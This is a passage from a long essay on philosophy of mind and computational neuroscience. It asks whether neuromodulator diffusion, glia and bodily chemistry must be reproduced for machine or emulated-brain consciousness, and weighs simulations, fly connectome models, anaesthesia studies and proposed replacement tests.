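Here *c* is the concentration, which now depends on place as well as time, and *s* is the rate of release there. The term ∇²*c* measures how far the concentration just around a point exceeds the concentration at the point, so diffusion raises *c* where the surroundings contain more. The diffusion coefficient *D* measures how quickly the molecules spread, and the clearance rate *k* measures how quickly they disappear. If *k* is 20 per second, the tissue removes about 2% of the molecules every millisecond.

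These two numbers determine how far a signal typically reaches:

*L* = √(*D*/*k*)

A molecule lasts 1/*k* on average, and the distance it diffuses grows with the square root of time, so its reach is *L* = √(*D*/*k*). With *D* = 240 square micrometres per second and *k* = 20 per second, a molecule lasts about 50 milliseconds and the reach is √12, or about 3.5 micrometres. The concentration falls gradually with distance. Around a single site that releases steadily, it is proportional to *e*^(−*r*/*L*)/*r* at distance *r*, so the concentration at 10 micrometres is a little under 1% of that at 1 micrometre.

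Realistic values for dopamine give similar answers. *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum* (Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion coefficient of about 322, which allows for the winding paths between cells. The pumps that remove dopamine can become saturated, but at low concentrations they remove a nearly constant fraction per second, a simplification that *Dopamine release, diffusion and uptake* attributes to earlier models. The removal rate works out at about 29 per second in the upper (dorsal) striatum and 9.5 in the lower (ventral) striatum, which gives a reach of about 3.4 micrometres in the dorsal striatum and 5.8 in the ventral. *Non-Synaptic Transmission and the Foundations of Affect* (Carvalho and Damasio, 2019) cites an effective radius of 2 to 8 micrometres. All of these figures depend partly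 on calculation because no current instrument can follow dopamine at so small a scale, as Özçete and colleagues point out.

The difference in clearance has large effects. When Ejdrup and colleagues simulated neurons firing steadily four times a second, the dorsal striatum had separate hot spots with almost no dopamine between them, while dopamine in the ventral striatum merged into a continuous background. The simulated regions differed only in that the ventral one had a third of the uptake capacity and slightly sparser release sites. This result conflicts with Özçete and colleagues' doubts about a steady background. Cocaine, which blocks the pumps, makes recorded signals in the dorsal striatum look more like ventral ones.

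The reach also changes with the circuit's activity. A burst of six spikes at 20 per second, from release sites within a cube 10 micrometres wide, overwhelmed the simulated pumps, and dopamine rose above 100 nanomolar in a region about ten times the size of the cube. A modeller therefore can't always treat *k* as fixed.

### A gas that passes through cells

Unlike dopamine, which has to diffuse around cells, nitric oxide passes straight through them because it is a small, uncharged molecule. A neuron therefore can't store it in vesicles, and releases it as soon as an enzyme makes it. Because the enzyme may be present throughout the neuron, the gas can escape from the whole surface.

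The shape of the neuron then matters. Husbands, Philippides and colleagues, in *Volume Signalling in Real and Robot Nervous Systems*, describe a simulation of a neuron that makes the gas in the outer part of its cell body for a tenth of a second. Some of the gas spreads inwards and is temporarily trapped, so the concentration at the centre stays high long after production stops. The gas reaches distant points only after a delay. A simpler model that treated the neuron as a single point would have missed the build-up of gas at the centre.

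They also modelled the mesh of very fine fibres that makes nitric oxide in the cerebral cortex. Most of these fibres are too thin to produce an effective concentration alone, but a dense enough group can do so together. Whether a fibre has any effect therefore depends on how close its neighbours are, even if it has no connection to them. The mesh probably helps to match blood supply to brain activity, since nitric oxide widens blood vessels.

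A functionalist can include all of this by adding a map of the tissue to the model and making the release term *s* depend on the neuron's shape.

### How evolution got round diffusion

Chemical signals that diffuse may be older than synapses. Jékely (2021), in *The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems*, proposes that the earliest nervous systems had no synapses, and that cells instead released small peptides to which any nearby cell with the right receptor responded. Such signalling can still be quite specific, because a cell that releases two peptides can affect some neighbours through one, some through the other and some through both.

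Diffusion limits how large such an animal can be, because a molecule takes a hundred times as long to diffuse ten times as far. A molecule with diffusion coefficient *D* typically takes a time of *r*²/6*D* to travel a distance *r*. For oxytocin, a peptide with a *D* of about 430 square micrometres per second, this is about a third of a second for 30 micrometres, six and a half minutes for a millimetre, and almost eleven hours for a centimetre. Jékely estimates that a peptide-releasing cell can signal over a few tens of micrometres at most.

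He thinks evolution overcame this limit in several ways. Animals covered surfaces with many cells of the same type, and the cells grew branches that released peptides over a wider area. Synapses may first have evolved to make these cells release their peptides together. Later, blood or a similar fluid carried peptides around the body.

If Jékely is right, evolution replaced slow diffusion with faster delivery while keeping many of the same signals. For those signals, reaching the right cells apparently mattered more than how the molecules travelled. This fits functionalism, although it is evidence about how bodies coordinate themselves, not about experience.

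### What a computer has to calculate

A modeller can solve the diffusion equation by dividing the tissue into small cubes, or voxels, and storing one concentration for each. A cubic millimetre contains a billion voxels 1 micrometre wide. In the simplest method, the computer calculates each voxel's next value from its present value and those of its six neighbours. This method becomes unstable when the time step is longer than *h*²/(6*D*), where *h* is the voxel width and *D* is the diffusion coefficient. With 1-micrometre voxels and *D* = 240 µm²/s, the computer needs about 1,440 steps for each simulated second.

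At the longest possible time step, each voxel takes the average of its six neighbours' previous concentrations and then loses about 1.4% to clearance. If one voxel starts with 600 molecules and the others are empty, each of its neighbours will have nearly 100 after one step. The original voxel will have none, which is unrealistic, so modellers usually take shorter steps.

Even at 1,440 steps a second, simulating one chemical in one cubic millimetre takes 1.44 trillion updates per simulated second. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the whole brain needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ updates. If each update takes ten arithmetic operations, simulating that one chemical in real time, without any neurons, would take about 17 exascale computers, each performing 10¹⁸ operations a second. Storing the chemical's concentrations would take almost 10 petabytes.

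These figures depend heavily on voxel size. Doubling the width of the voxels divides their number by eight and the number of steps by four, so the work falls by a factor of 32. A single exascale computer could then do that work. Ejdrup and colleagues compared several widths and chose 1 micrometre. At that width, most concentrations were within 2% of those in a finer simulation, and larger errors occurred mainly in the small regions with the most dopamine.

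Another question, how the clustering of dopamine pumps affects clearance, required voxels only 20 nanometres wide. Pumps can crowd together on a neuron's surface, where they deplete the dopamine around them and so have less to remove. The simulation suggested that this slows clearance overall. Applying such a fine grid to the whole brain would increase the computation about 300 million times. But a modeller who knew how much crowding slowed clearance could reduce *k* in a coarser model.

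The smooth equation also cannot represent individual molecules. At 10 nanomolar, the fluid in a 1-micrometre voxel contains only about one dopamine molecule on average, and the equation gives only that average. If the random movements of single molecules matter, the program has to simulate those too.

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao warns that some large simulations may need so much computing power that they are physically impossible in the time and space available. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes enormous computing power. This is a serious worry for simulating every atom, but much less so for simulating diffusion, where a single concentration can often replace the paths of many molecules. Even if the simulation were impossible, that would rule out only digital computers.

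### Robots with imaginary gas

A simulation of spreading chemicals doesn't always have to be expensive. In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (1998), Husbands, Smith and colleagues introduced GasNets, artificial neural networks whose units can release an imaginary gas modelled loosely on nitric oxide. Each unit has a position on a flat plane. It starts to release gas when its own activity, or the gas around it, passes a threshold. At a distance *d* from the unit, the concentration is:

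*C* = *C*₀ *e*^(−2*d*/*r*) *T*(*t*)

Here *C*₀ is a constant, *r* is the greatest distance the gas can reach, and *T*(*t*) rises while the unit releases gas and falls afterwards. The program sets the concentration to zero beyond *r*. One gas raises the gain of the units it reaches and another lowers it, as the modulator did in the one-unit model described earlier.

Husbands and colleagues used simulated evolution to design GasNets that could steer a robot. The robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under changing light, using only a few pixels from its camera. A network succeeded if it reached the triangle 30 times in a row from random starting positions. Otherwise identical networks evolved successful behaviour in fewer generations with the gas switched on than with it switched off. The successful networks also worked on a real robot.

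A unit's position here is a pair of stored numbers. If a programmer changed them so that the unit lay outside another unit's gas cloud, the gas would no longer change its gain, and the robot might drive to the wrong shape. The program uses a crude formula for distance instead of solving the diffusion equation, and that is enough to make nearby units affect one another without a connection.

The experiment is less informative about how useful spatial spread is, because switching off the gas also stopped the units' gain from changing. The advantage may have come from the changes in gain rather than their dependence on position. A fairer test would compare GasNets with networks in which a modulator reached every unit equally. Since nobody supposes that the robot felt anything, the experiment also can't show whether experience would survive the change from real space to stored coordinates.

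### What "spread out" could mean

People who think that spatial spread matters to experience could mean spatial layout, with the parts of the system at particular distances from one another. They could also mean simultaneity, with many parts changing at the same time, or mutual influence, with each part affecting and responding to the others. These usually occur together in brain tissue, but they can occur separately.

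Suppose engineers moved the cells of a brain many metres apart, each in its own bath of fluid. Sensors and tiny pumps would give every cell the molecules it would have received in the intact brain, at the same moments, and fast cables would replace the electrical connections. Despite the new layout, the cells would still change together and affect one another. Someone who thinks the person would stop feeling anything has to explain why distance matters when it makes no difference to any cell. Intuitions about such a strange case are weak evidence, but the best-developed arguments don't depend on layout for its own sake.

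### Rhythms and the unity of experience

Godfrey-Smith points out that an experience has many aspects at once. A person may be looking at a face while dimly aware of background noise, sore feet and a low mood. He calls the total way things feel at a moment an experiential profile, and thinks that large-scale dynamic patterns in the brain help explain why its aspects form a single experience.

These patterns include the rhythms that scalp electrodes can detect. They come largely from ions crossing the membranes of many cells, in amounts too small to make the cells fire. They are therefore mainly electrical, unlike a cloud of dopamine, although neuromodulators can affect them. Chandaria and colleagues connect the two by noting that changes in the ions around neurons help drive brain rhythms. Theories that place consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field make a similar claim about a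 different kind of field.

Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from fruit flies. Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. The researchers could tell which object a fly was attending to because its brain activity followed that object's flicker. The flies usually preferred the large object. After the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and one of the brain's own faster rhythms synchronized with its flicker. In earlier work, brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles a second became much weaker when flies entered a sleep-like state, but a slower wave did not.

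So these rhythms are related to attention and wakefulness even in a tiny brain. Godfrey-Smith's point that many influences can alter one rhythm at once plausibly explains how those influences combine, but it doesn't explain why the resulting pattern should feel like anything. An unconscious system could also bring information together this way.

The argument requires the cells to influence one another, because they have to join in a common pattern, and it requires at least rough simultaneity, because a rhythm depends on timing. It doesn't require molecules to diffuse or cells to lie at particular distances from one another. Godfrey-Smith says the relevant properties must be "realized in the artificial system, not just modeled", which rules out an ordinary computer. But he thinks engineers might be able to build hardware with similar patterns, perhaps from non-living materials.

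Ned Block asks why flickering electric lights don't disturb experience more, and his question is a good test of this view. The fly experiment makes the question more pressing because it shows a brain rhythm locking onto an external flicker.

One possible answer is that most electric lights flicker too fast for much of the brain to follow. Slower flicker, with bright light flashing ten to twenty times a second, can make people see patterns and colours that aren't there, and it can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. But flashes also make neurons in the visual system fire, so these effects don't show that the large-scale rhythm is responsible. Godfrey-Smith's view would have stronger support if changing the rhythm altered experience even when individual neurons fired much as before.

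### Nerves exposed to the body's chemistry

Gil Carvalho and Antonio Damasio focus more on feelings such as hunger, pain and unease than on the unity of experience. They think these feelings depend on interoception, the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal state. Many of the nerve fibres involved lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in other nerves. Without it, the fibres are more exposed to chemicals in the surrounding fluid.

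Some of the nerve cells are also exposed to the blood, because the clusters of sensory neurons beside the spinal cord have leaky blood vessels around their cell bodies. When researchers injected a labelled blood protein into a vein, it collected around these cell bodies but not around the nearby nerve fibres. Carvalho and Damasio suggest that chemicals in the blood can therefore change how the neurons respond without a synapse. They think this slow, imprecise signalling suits moods and feelings, while vision and movement need the speed of synapses.

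Carvalho and Damasio (2021) go further in *Interoception and the origin of feelings*, arguing that direct contact between nerves and the rest of the body plausibly explains why feelings have a subjective quality, and so why they are conscious.

The anatomy makes it likely that the body's chemistry influences feelings, but it supports this further claim much less. The nerves of the gut have similarly leaky blood vessels, yet much of what they do goes unnoticed, so exposure to the body's chemistry isn't enough for a conscious feeling. It may not be necessary for experience either. Carvalho and Damasio say the senses directed at the outside world lack these features, yet people consciously see red and hear music. They could reply that seeing and hearing are conscious only against a background of bodily feeling. That would save the theory, but it needs separate evidence.

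Carvalho and Damasio's argument requires body and nerves to affect each other through direct chemical contact. It doesn't require simultaneity, as Godfrey-Smith's does, because the signals can take minutes. A computer that simulated only the brain would leave out this contact, but one that also simulated the body could include every effect of it. Carvalho and Damasio would then have to argue that simulated contact isn't enough.

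### Whether simulated neighbours influence one another

A functionalist can answer that simulated neighbours do affect one another. Raising the concentration stored for one voxel raises the values of its six neighbours at the next step, then those of their neighbours, and some of the change comes back to the original voxel. These are physical changes in the computer. The computer calculates every voxel's new value before using any of them, so within the simulation the voxels also change together.

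The critic can reply that the stored numbers do none of this themselves. A programmer could store the voxels at random locations in the computer's memory and get the same results, as long as the list of neighbours was correct. In tissue, molecules reach neighbouring cells without any such list.

Scattering the numbers is not a serious problem by itself. Long axons let neurons on opposite sides of the brain affect each other more strongly than cells that lie side by side, so even in a brain, neighbours need not be physically close. The list of neighbours is also a physical part of the computer that determines which values affect which. The critic's better objection, which came up with the two neurons and their shared modulator, is that a single processor does the work of every part in turn. Godfrey-Smith and the functionalist still disagree about whether this matters.

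A different machine avoids the objection. Engineers could build a three-dimensional grid of electrical junctions, with resistors joining each junction to its six neighbours, and a capacitor and a larger resistor connecting it to ground in parallel. Charge would spread through the grid and gradually leak away. On scales larger than the gap between junctions, the voltages would obey the same equation as dopamine concentration. If the resistance to ground was twelve times the resistance between neighbours, a signal would reach √12, or about 3.5, junctions.

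The junctions in this grid lie side by side in physical space, change at the same time and affect one another directly, so nothing has to process them one by one. If experience needs spatial layout, simultaneity or mutual influence, a device without neurochemistry could have all three. Carvalho and Damasio would also want the device to have a body whose condition affected the grid directly. A critic who accepts all this but still thinks experience requires diffusing molecules has to explain what they add that moving charge does not, since the grid already has spatial spread.

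## What evidence could decide

The objections from chemistry, continuity and diffusion conflate two questions that need different evidence. The first is which variables a system needs to work as a brain does. The second is whether a system that worked exactly as a brain does could still have a different experience, or none. Researchers can answer the first by removing a chemical or a type of cell and measuring what changes. The second is much harder to answer by experiment, because experiments detect differences in what a system does, and this system would do exactly what a brain does.

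### What fly and worm models leave out

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define a brain emulation as a model that produces the brain's outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but it wouldn't be an emulation, because it produces its sentences in a different way. They report that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation. Nobody knows whether a faithful emulation would need it, or glia, or the diffusion of signalling molecules. They call this a strictly empirical question, which seems right if "faithful" means faithful to what the brain does.

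The fruit fly now offers the best test. *FPGAFly* (2026) runs a network of about 166,700 fly neurons on a single programmable chip, so size is no longer the main obstacle to simulating an insect's nervous system. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned the wiring map of one female fly into a network of 172,433 simple spiking units, without tuning it to any task (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). They put the network in a simulated body to search nine walled arenas for the sources of an odour, and it reached 95% of them. A network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners reached 18%, and a random walk reached about 7%.

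This network had no neuromodulators. It included 6,281 glial cells, which Minnick and colleagues treated as ordinary units, but all the non-neuronal cells together produced only 0.003% of the spikes. A fly therefore seems able to find its way to a smell without neuromodulators or glia.

That conclusion would be premature, because the network contributed less than the result suggests. The researchers hand-wrote a rule that compares the odour on the fly's left and right and turns the body accordingly, and the body's software supplied the walking pattern. For steering by smell, the network mainly supplied one number representing how attractive the odour was. When the researchers removed the region that produces this number, the fly reached none of the three sources in a smaller arena. When they then fixed the number by hand near its normal value, the fly reached all three.

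Learning did need something like a neuromodulator. The researchers added a signal that stood in for dopamine and weakened certain synapses while the simulated fly was searching. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour, and afterwards none did. At first the signal had almost the same effect when the odour was absent, so the flies weren't learning about the odour. They did so only after the researchers cut one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength. As a functionalist would expect, a number could replace dopamine here, but it reproduced only a small part of what dopamine does, and the researchers imposed it from outside instead of letting the network's own dopamine neurons produce it.

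Some of the model's failures had nothing to do with chemistry. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its motor neuron, because the electrical synapse that connects them in a real fly is missing from the wiring map. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity in the legs on one side, but the model had no background activity to reduce. Minnick and colleagues point out that a modeller could add each missing ingredient separately and score the result on the same tests. This is probably the best available way to find out which behaviours need neuromodulators.

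There is already stronger evidence that models of the worm *C. elegans* need to include neuromodulators. Randi and colleagues found that the worm's wiring predicts its signals badly and that some signals disappear in mutants with impaired chemical release. According to *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025), each neuron has on average about 79 links through diffusing chemicals and about 8 through synapses. In that study's very simplified model, where each neuron is either on or off, the chemical links usually couldn't produce large-scale activity by themselves, which fits the idea that they mostly adjust activity that the synapses generate.

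Glia have had much less attention. According to a comment under an Asimov Press article, almost no computational brain models simulate them. The success or failure of current models is therefore weak evidence about whether a brain model needs glia. The fish experiments described earlier are much better evidence, because the researchers interfered with the astrocytes and the behaviour changed.

Public excitement about this work exceeds what it has shown. In September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), explains that the Beat Saber demonstration hardly used its visual input and that its creator had overtrained it on one song. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the neurons'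 electrical properties. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains aren't conscious. The missing details support the first conclusion well but don't establish the second, because a system can lack a fly's organisation and still have some other organisation that matters for consciousness. A human emulation is much further off, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away.

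### Astrocytes under anaesthesia

Anaesthetics seem to offer a more direct way to study consciousness, because they remove it reversibly. Most research on them has concentrated on neurons. *General anesthesia selectively disrupts astrocyte calcium signaling in the awake mouse cortex* (Thrane et al., 2012) reports calcium imaging of cortical astrocytes in awake, head-restrained mice, which were then given one of three common anaesthetics or a combination of them. All three strongly suppressed the astrocytes' calcium signals, including widespread, synchronised rises that seemed to accompany arousal. Even doses too low to change how neurons responded to a touch on the whiskers suppressed astrocyte signalling.

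The low-dose result suggests that reduced neuronal activity doesn't fully explain why the astrocytes become less active. Thrane and colleagues proposed that anaesthetics might sedate animals partly by acting on glia.

But mice can apparently stay awake without most of the large calcium signals in astrocytes. Those signals depend on IP3R2, a channel that releases calcium from stores inside the cell. Petravicz and colleagues (2014) deleted IP3R2 from the astrocytes of mice and gave the animals a broad set of behavioural tests. The mice moved, sensed and learned a water maze normally, and showed no unusual anxiety. This suggests that waking consciousness doesn't require these signals, assuming that unconscious mice couldn't do all this.

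However, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) found that most calcium activity in astrocytes occurs in the fine branches, and that much of this activity survives in mice without IP3R2. Bojarskaite and colleagues (2020) found that such mice also wake briefly from sleep more often. The large signals therefore help to regulate sleep, but mice can be awake without them. It is still unknown whether wakefulness requires the smaller signals.

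Even a perfect match between astrocyte signals and waking would not show that consciousness needs those signals. People's eyes are usually open when they are awake, but closing them doesn't make anyone unconscious. Arousal releases noradrenaline, which raises calcium in astrocytes, so the calcium could be a side effect of waking up. An anaesthetic could also act on astrocytes and on consciousness by separate routes. Researchers would have to block all the calcium signals in an awake animal to test whether consciousness needs them, and bring them back in an anaesthetised animal to test whether they help to restore it. If the first animal lost consciousness and the second began to regain it, a functionalist would add astrocyte calcium to the model.

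The philosopher Bradford Saad (2024) argues in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that research on humans alone can't rule out consciousness in machines, however closely a neural state correlates with consciousness. Even if people had a certain neural state whenever they were conscious and never otherwise, they might also have a certain functional state on exactly those occasions, and that functional state might be enough for consciousness in a machine with no neurons. Or a machine might be conscious because of some state of silicon that no human brain can have.

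### Why reports can't settle it

People learn about one another's experiences mainly through reports and behaviour. This works well among humans because they share both organisation and chemistry, so a person can believe a friend who says her tooth hurts without knowing which of the two matters.

A report of pain is the end of a chain of causes that runs, for example, from a damaged tooth through the brain to the muscles of the mouth. If a functional duplicate of a person has the same chain, it will say the same words. It will also wince, avoid the dentist and, if asked, insist that it really does feel pain, whether or not it feels anything. More careful questioning won't show whether it feels pain, because the same organisation produces the answers. Measuring the causal relations that the duplicate shares with the original won't show this either.

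Scientific theories of consciousness rest on evidence from humans and other animals. In a 2026 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd points out that this evidence usually fits both a computational reading and a biological one. Suppose researchers showed that people are conscious of whatever information their brains broadcast widely. This could be because broadcasting is enough for consciousness, or because it is enough only when neurons do it. The philosopher Tom McClelland concludes that we should stay agnostic about machines until someone explains why a physical process produces experience at all. De Weerd thinks this is premature, since biological naturalists have barely begun to work out what their theories predict.

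### Chips, hemispheres and substitute chemicals

Several proposed tests are meant to get round the problem by having people report on their own experience. In one, from the philosopher Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019), surgeons substitute a chip for a part of someone's brain that contributes to consciousness, and the person says whether anything is missing. If some part of their experience disappears, and engineers keep failing to restore it with better chips, Schneider would take this as a sign that the chips are made of the wrong material.

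A failed chip would be ambiguous, though. If the patient says "half of my visual field has gone", the chip has caused the rest of the brain to produce different words, so it did not do everything the neurons did, and a functionalist expects bad copies to cause losses. A successful chip would be just as ambiguous, because it would leave the patient's words unchanged even if part of their experience had vanished, as in the neuron-replacement arguments. De Weerd says those arguments have an "audience problem", meaning that they persuade mainly people who already doubt that biology matters, and the chip test has the same problem.

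The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed connecting one hemisphere of a person's brain to an artificial hemisphere. Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field, yet people see a single scene. If someone with one living and one artificial hemisphere still saw a single scene, the artificial hemisphere would apparently be contributing experience of its own.

The person could report seeing the whole scene even if the artificial hemisphere felt nothing. If the living hemisphere does the talking, what it says about the far half of the scene depends on the signals that reach it across the link, and an unfeeling artificial hemisphere could send the same signals. A defender of the test could limit the link so that too little information crosses for the living hemisphere to construct the missing half by itself. But if the person still reported a whole scene, the limited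 signals must have been enough to produce that report. The engineers would also have to reproduce the neuromodulators that the brainstem sends to both hemispheres. If they left these out, the test could fail for reasons unrelated to whether silicon can feel.

A chemical version would better test the objections about dopamine. Researchers would replace dopamine with another molecule and adjust the dopamine receptors, pumps and enzymes until every cell responded as before. Volunteers would then compare colours, pains and moods without knowing which molecule they had. No existing substitution comes close to this, including the orexin drugs and xenon isotopes described earlier.

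The views make different predictions about what the person would experience:

| View | Chip that preserves every interaction | Artificial hemisphere that sends the right signals | Substitute with all of dopamine's effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate independence | Same experience | One whole scene | Same experience |
| Experience needs an electrochemical mechanism | Some experience changes or disappears | Only the living half contributes | Same experience, if the mechanism is similar enough |
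| Experience needs dopamine itself | Changes if the chip replaces dopamine | Only the living half contributes | Experience changes |

The tests can show whether anyone can build the devices in the column headings, which matters because Cao doubts that a chip could do everything a neuron does. If the devices work perfectly, though, the tests can't show which row is right, because the person would give the same report in every case in the table.

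### How much an unchanged report is worth

Whether an unchanged report counts as evidence depends on how probable it is under each view. Let *S* be substrate independence, *B* the biological view, and *U* the result that a person's reports don't change after a replacement. By Bayes's rule, as in the comb jelly example, observing *U* multiplies the odds of *S* against *B* by *P*(*U* | *S*) / *P*(*U* | *B*).

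Suppose both views predict unchanged reports with probability 0.95, where the remaining 0.05 allows for surgical accidents. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so unchanged reports favour neither view. Someone who started at 50% would still be at 50% after a thousand such operations.

Suppose instead that unchanged reports have a probability of only 0.5 if the biological view is true. Even odds then become 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1, and the probability of substrate independence rises to about 66%. If the reports did change, the odds would become 0.05 to 0.5, or 1 to 10, and the probability would fall to about 9%. The drop is this large only if we are confident that the device was a good copy. Both sides should expect early, clumsy devices to fail, so changed reports from one of them would be much weaker evidence against substrate independence.

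Both figures for the biological view are reasonable, because Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalist and each figure suits one of them. The figure of 0.5 suits someone who expects artificial parts to function less well than biological ones, while 0.95 suits someone who expects a patient to behave normally despite losing part of their experience.

This limits what experiments can achieve. Suppose someone gives substrate independence a probability of 50% and each of the two biological views 25%. After one successful replacement, substrate independence is at about 57%, the view that computers will fall short is at 15%, and the view that they will work but not feel is at 28%. After ten independent successes, the view that computers will fall short is close to 0%, but the ratio between the other two is still two to one. Substrate independence can therefore approach 67% but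 never pass it. The view that computers will work but not feel also rises, from 25% to about 33%, even though every experiment succeeded.

### Comparing species

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal consciousness, has suggested a test that needs no artificial brains. If a biological property is necessary for consciousness, it should occur in every species that shows independent signs of consciousness. De Weerd discusses the example of warm-bloodedness, which the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks is necessary. Birch's candidate signs include certain kinds of learning, such as linking two events separated in time. If cold-blooded animals also learned in these ways, that would be evidence against Humphrey's theory.

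The test is better at ruling out particular neurochemicals than the whole neurochemical system. Insects have little or no noradrenaline, so if they showed convincing signs of consciousness, noradrenaline could not be necessary. But the animals with the strongest claims to consciousness all use some neuromodulators and all have a metabolism, so comparing them can't show whether either is necessary. Birch thinks that retreating to properties shared by all living things would be a desperate way to save biological naturalism. De Weerd replies that some people who emphasise metabolism, such as Godfrey-Smith, aren't retreating, because they have independent reasons for doing so.

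The test has two other weaknesses. First, the two sides may not agree on the signs of consciousness. Humphrey, for instance, prefers playful exploration of sensations to the learning tests. Second, a positive result would not settle whether machines can be conscious. Humphrey thinks warmth matters because it makes nerves conduct faster and more steadily. If so, a cold machine with fast, steady circuits might have everything that warmth provides. A machine might also get what neuromodulators provide by other means, so even a perfect association across species would need an explanation of what neuromodulators contribute.

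### Putting a required material into a model

Chandaria and colleagues have built a Bayesian model that can include a claim such as Block's meat hypothesis as a "realisability constraint", a limit on what may carry out a functional role. The model then counts evidence that a system performs the role only if the required kind of mechanism performs it. For a computational functionalist, an algorithm that combines information would count towards consciousness on any hardware, but under Block's constraint it would not count if it ran on a chip.

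The model then averages over the five levels described earlier:

*P*(*C* | *E*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *P*(*C*ᵢ | *E*)

Here *C* is the claim that the system is conscious, *E* is the evidence about it, and *w*ᵢ is someone's confidence that level *i* is the level that matters. *P*(*C*ᵢ | *E*) is the probability, given *E*, that the system has the organisation that is sufficient for consciousness according to theories at level *i*.

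Suppose someone is assessing a digital emulation of a human brain that includes every neuromodulator and astrocyte. To use invented numbers, they put half of their confidence in the computational level and half in the level of bodily self-maintenance. The emulation might score 0.95 for computation and 0.1 for self-maintenance, which averages to about 0.53. If they add Block's constraint to the computational level, the computation score might fall to 0.05 and the average to about 0.08. The emulation is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from a philosophical assumption.

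Chandaria and colleagues explicitly assume that evidence about a system doesn't bear on which level matters, so the weights *w*ᵢ stay fixed however much evidence comes in. When they tried different assumptions and different readings of the evidence on current language models, the results ran from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and they warn against treating this as an established range. The model makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but it can't settle who is right. They mention an alternative by Tim Bayne and others that would let evidence change the weights, by extending tests gradually from clear cases of consciousness to less familiar ones.

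Whether experiments could help depends on whether the constraint is indirect or direct. A constraint is indirect if consciousness depends on a role that only a certain mechanism can in fact perform. Engineers could refute a claim of this kind by getting something else to perform the role. If the constraint is direct, the mechanism matters in itself, and no successful device could refute that claim. Chandaria and colleagues note, however, that physics may describe even the smallest particles only by what they do. If there is nothing more to the particles than that, a claim of direct constraint is really a functional claim at a very fine grain.

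### What a biological requirement would say

Since experiments can't fully settle the question, much depends on how the remaining disagreement is stated. Saad thinks the usual formulations miss the important claim. He proposes the "biological requirement", the claim that, given the actual laws of nature, anything that has an experience must have a biological state. He doesn't argue that this is true, only that if biology makes conscious machines impossible, it does so by making this claim true. People can therefore ask whether any discovery makes the requirement more likely.

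The requirement is weaker than the view that biological states are enough to produce experience. Someone could hold that seeing a tomato depends on both the brain and the tomato, and still think the brain's part has to be biological.

Most findings about neuromodulators do very little to support the requirement. Everyone already predicted, for example, that dopamine would change how people feel. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on the simulation argument, which Saad quotes, assumes that neurotransmitters and other chemicals affect experience only by influencing computation. Saad points out that this assumption concerns which experiences someone has and leaves open what it takes to have any. Showing that serotonin alters moods in some non-computational way would refute the assumption, but it would be far from showing that a system without serotonin, or without any biology, feels nothing.

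### Aliens and the burden of proof

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jeremy Pober also challenge biological naturalists by arguing that the observable universe is so large that beings with complex behaviour have probably evolved in it many times, and from various materials. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if only humans and a few others among these equally sophisticated beings were conscious. This argument relies on the Copernican principle that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special position. If the argument works, consciousness doesn't depend on our particular molecules, and anyone who still excludes computers must explain why some differences in material matter and others don't.

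Aliens with a different biochemistry might well have no dopamine, and it would be odd if that alone left them all without feelings. This is a good argument against the claim that dopamine itself is necessary for feelings.

This argument is much weaker against the claim that life is necessary for consciousness. Evolved aliens would presumably be alive, since they would take in energy, maintain their bodies and die. A biological naturalist like Seth, who allows that life might not be based on carbon, can accept that they are all conscious and still deny that a computer is. The argument gives a reason not to single out humans among evolved beings, but computers did not evolve, so drawing the line at living things isn't arbitrary. Schwitzgebel can fairly ask why being alive should matter, but that was already the main difficulty for biological naturalism, and his argument about aliens doesn't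 make it worse.

Schwitzgebel also raises a separate problem for each kind of biological naturalist. Those who think computers will fall short have to name an ability that consciousness requires and show that ordinary computers could never have it. If frogs are conscious, this view implies that no ordinary computer will ever match a frog's abilities. Schwitzgebel thinks computers aren't yet good at dealing with a complex world in real time, but may well become so. Those who think computers could match a frog and feel nothing have to accept that consciousness makes no difference to any of the psychological abilities usually associated with it. He finds this possible but unnatural, and puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts it.

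A biological naturalist has a reasonable answer to this last point. Wings matter to how birds fly, even though helicopters fly without them. Similarly, experience could be how animals learn flexibly and weigh their needs, while a computer does these things in another way. Consciousness would then have an important psychological role in every creature that has it, though other things could fill that role too. This fits de Weerd's observation that most biological naturalists are fine-grained functionalists who object to how much detail computational theories ignore.

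They can also argue for their conclusion by explaining a general feature of experience. De Weerd describes a strategy with two steps, first showing that a biological property accounts for the feature and then showing that no experience could lack it. Milinkovic and Aru, for example, connect the unity of experience with the way the brain's processes depend on one another across scales. If they are right and unity is essential to experience, a system without this dependence can't be conscious.

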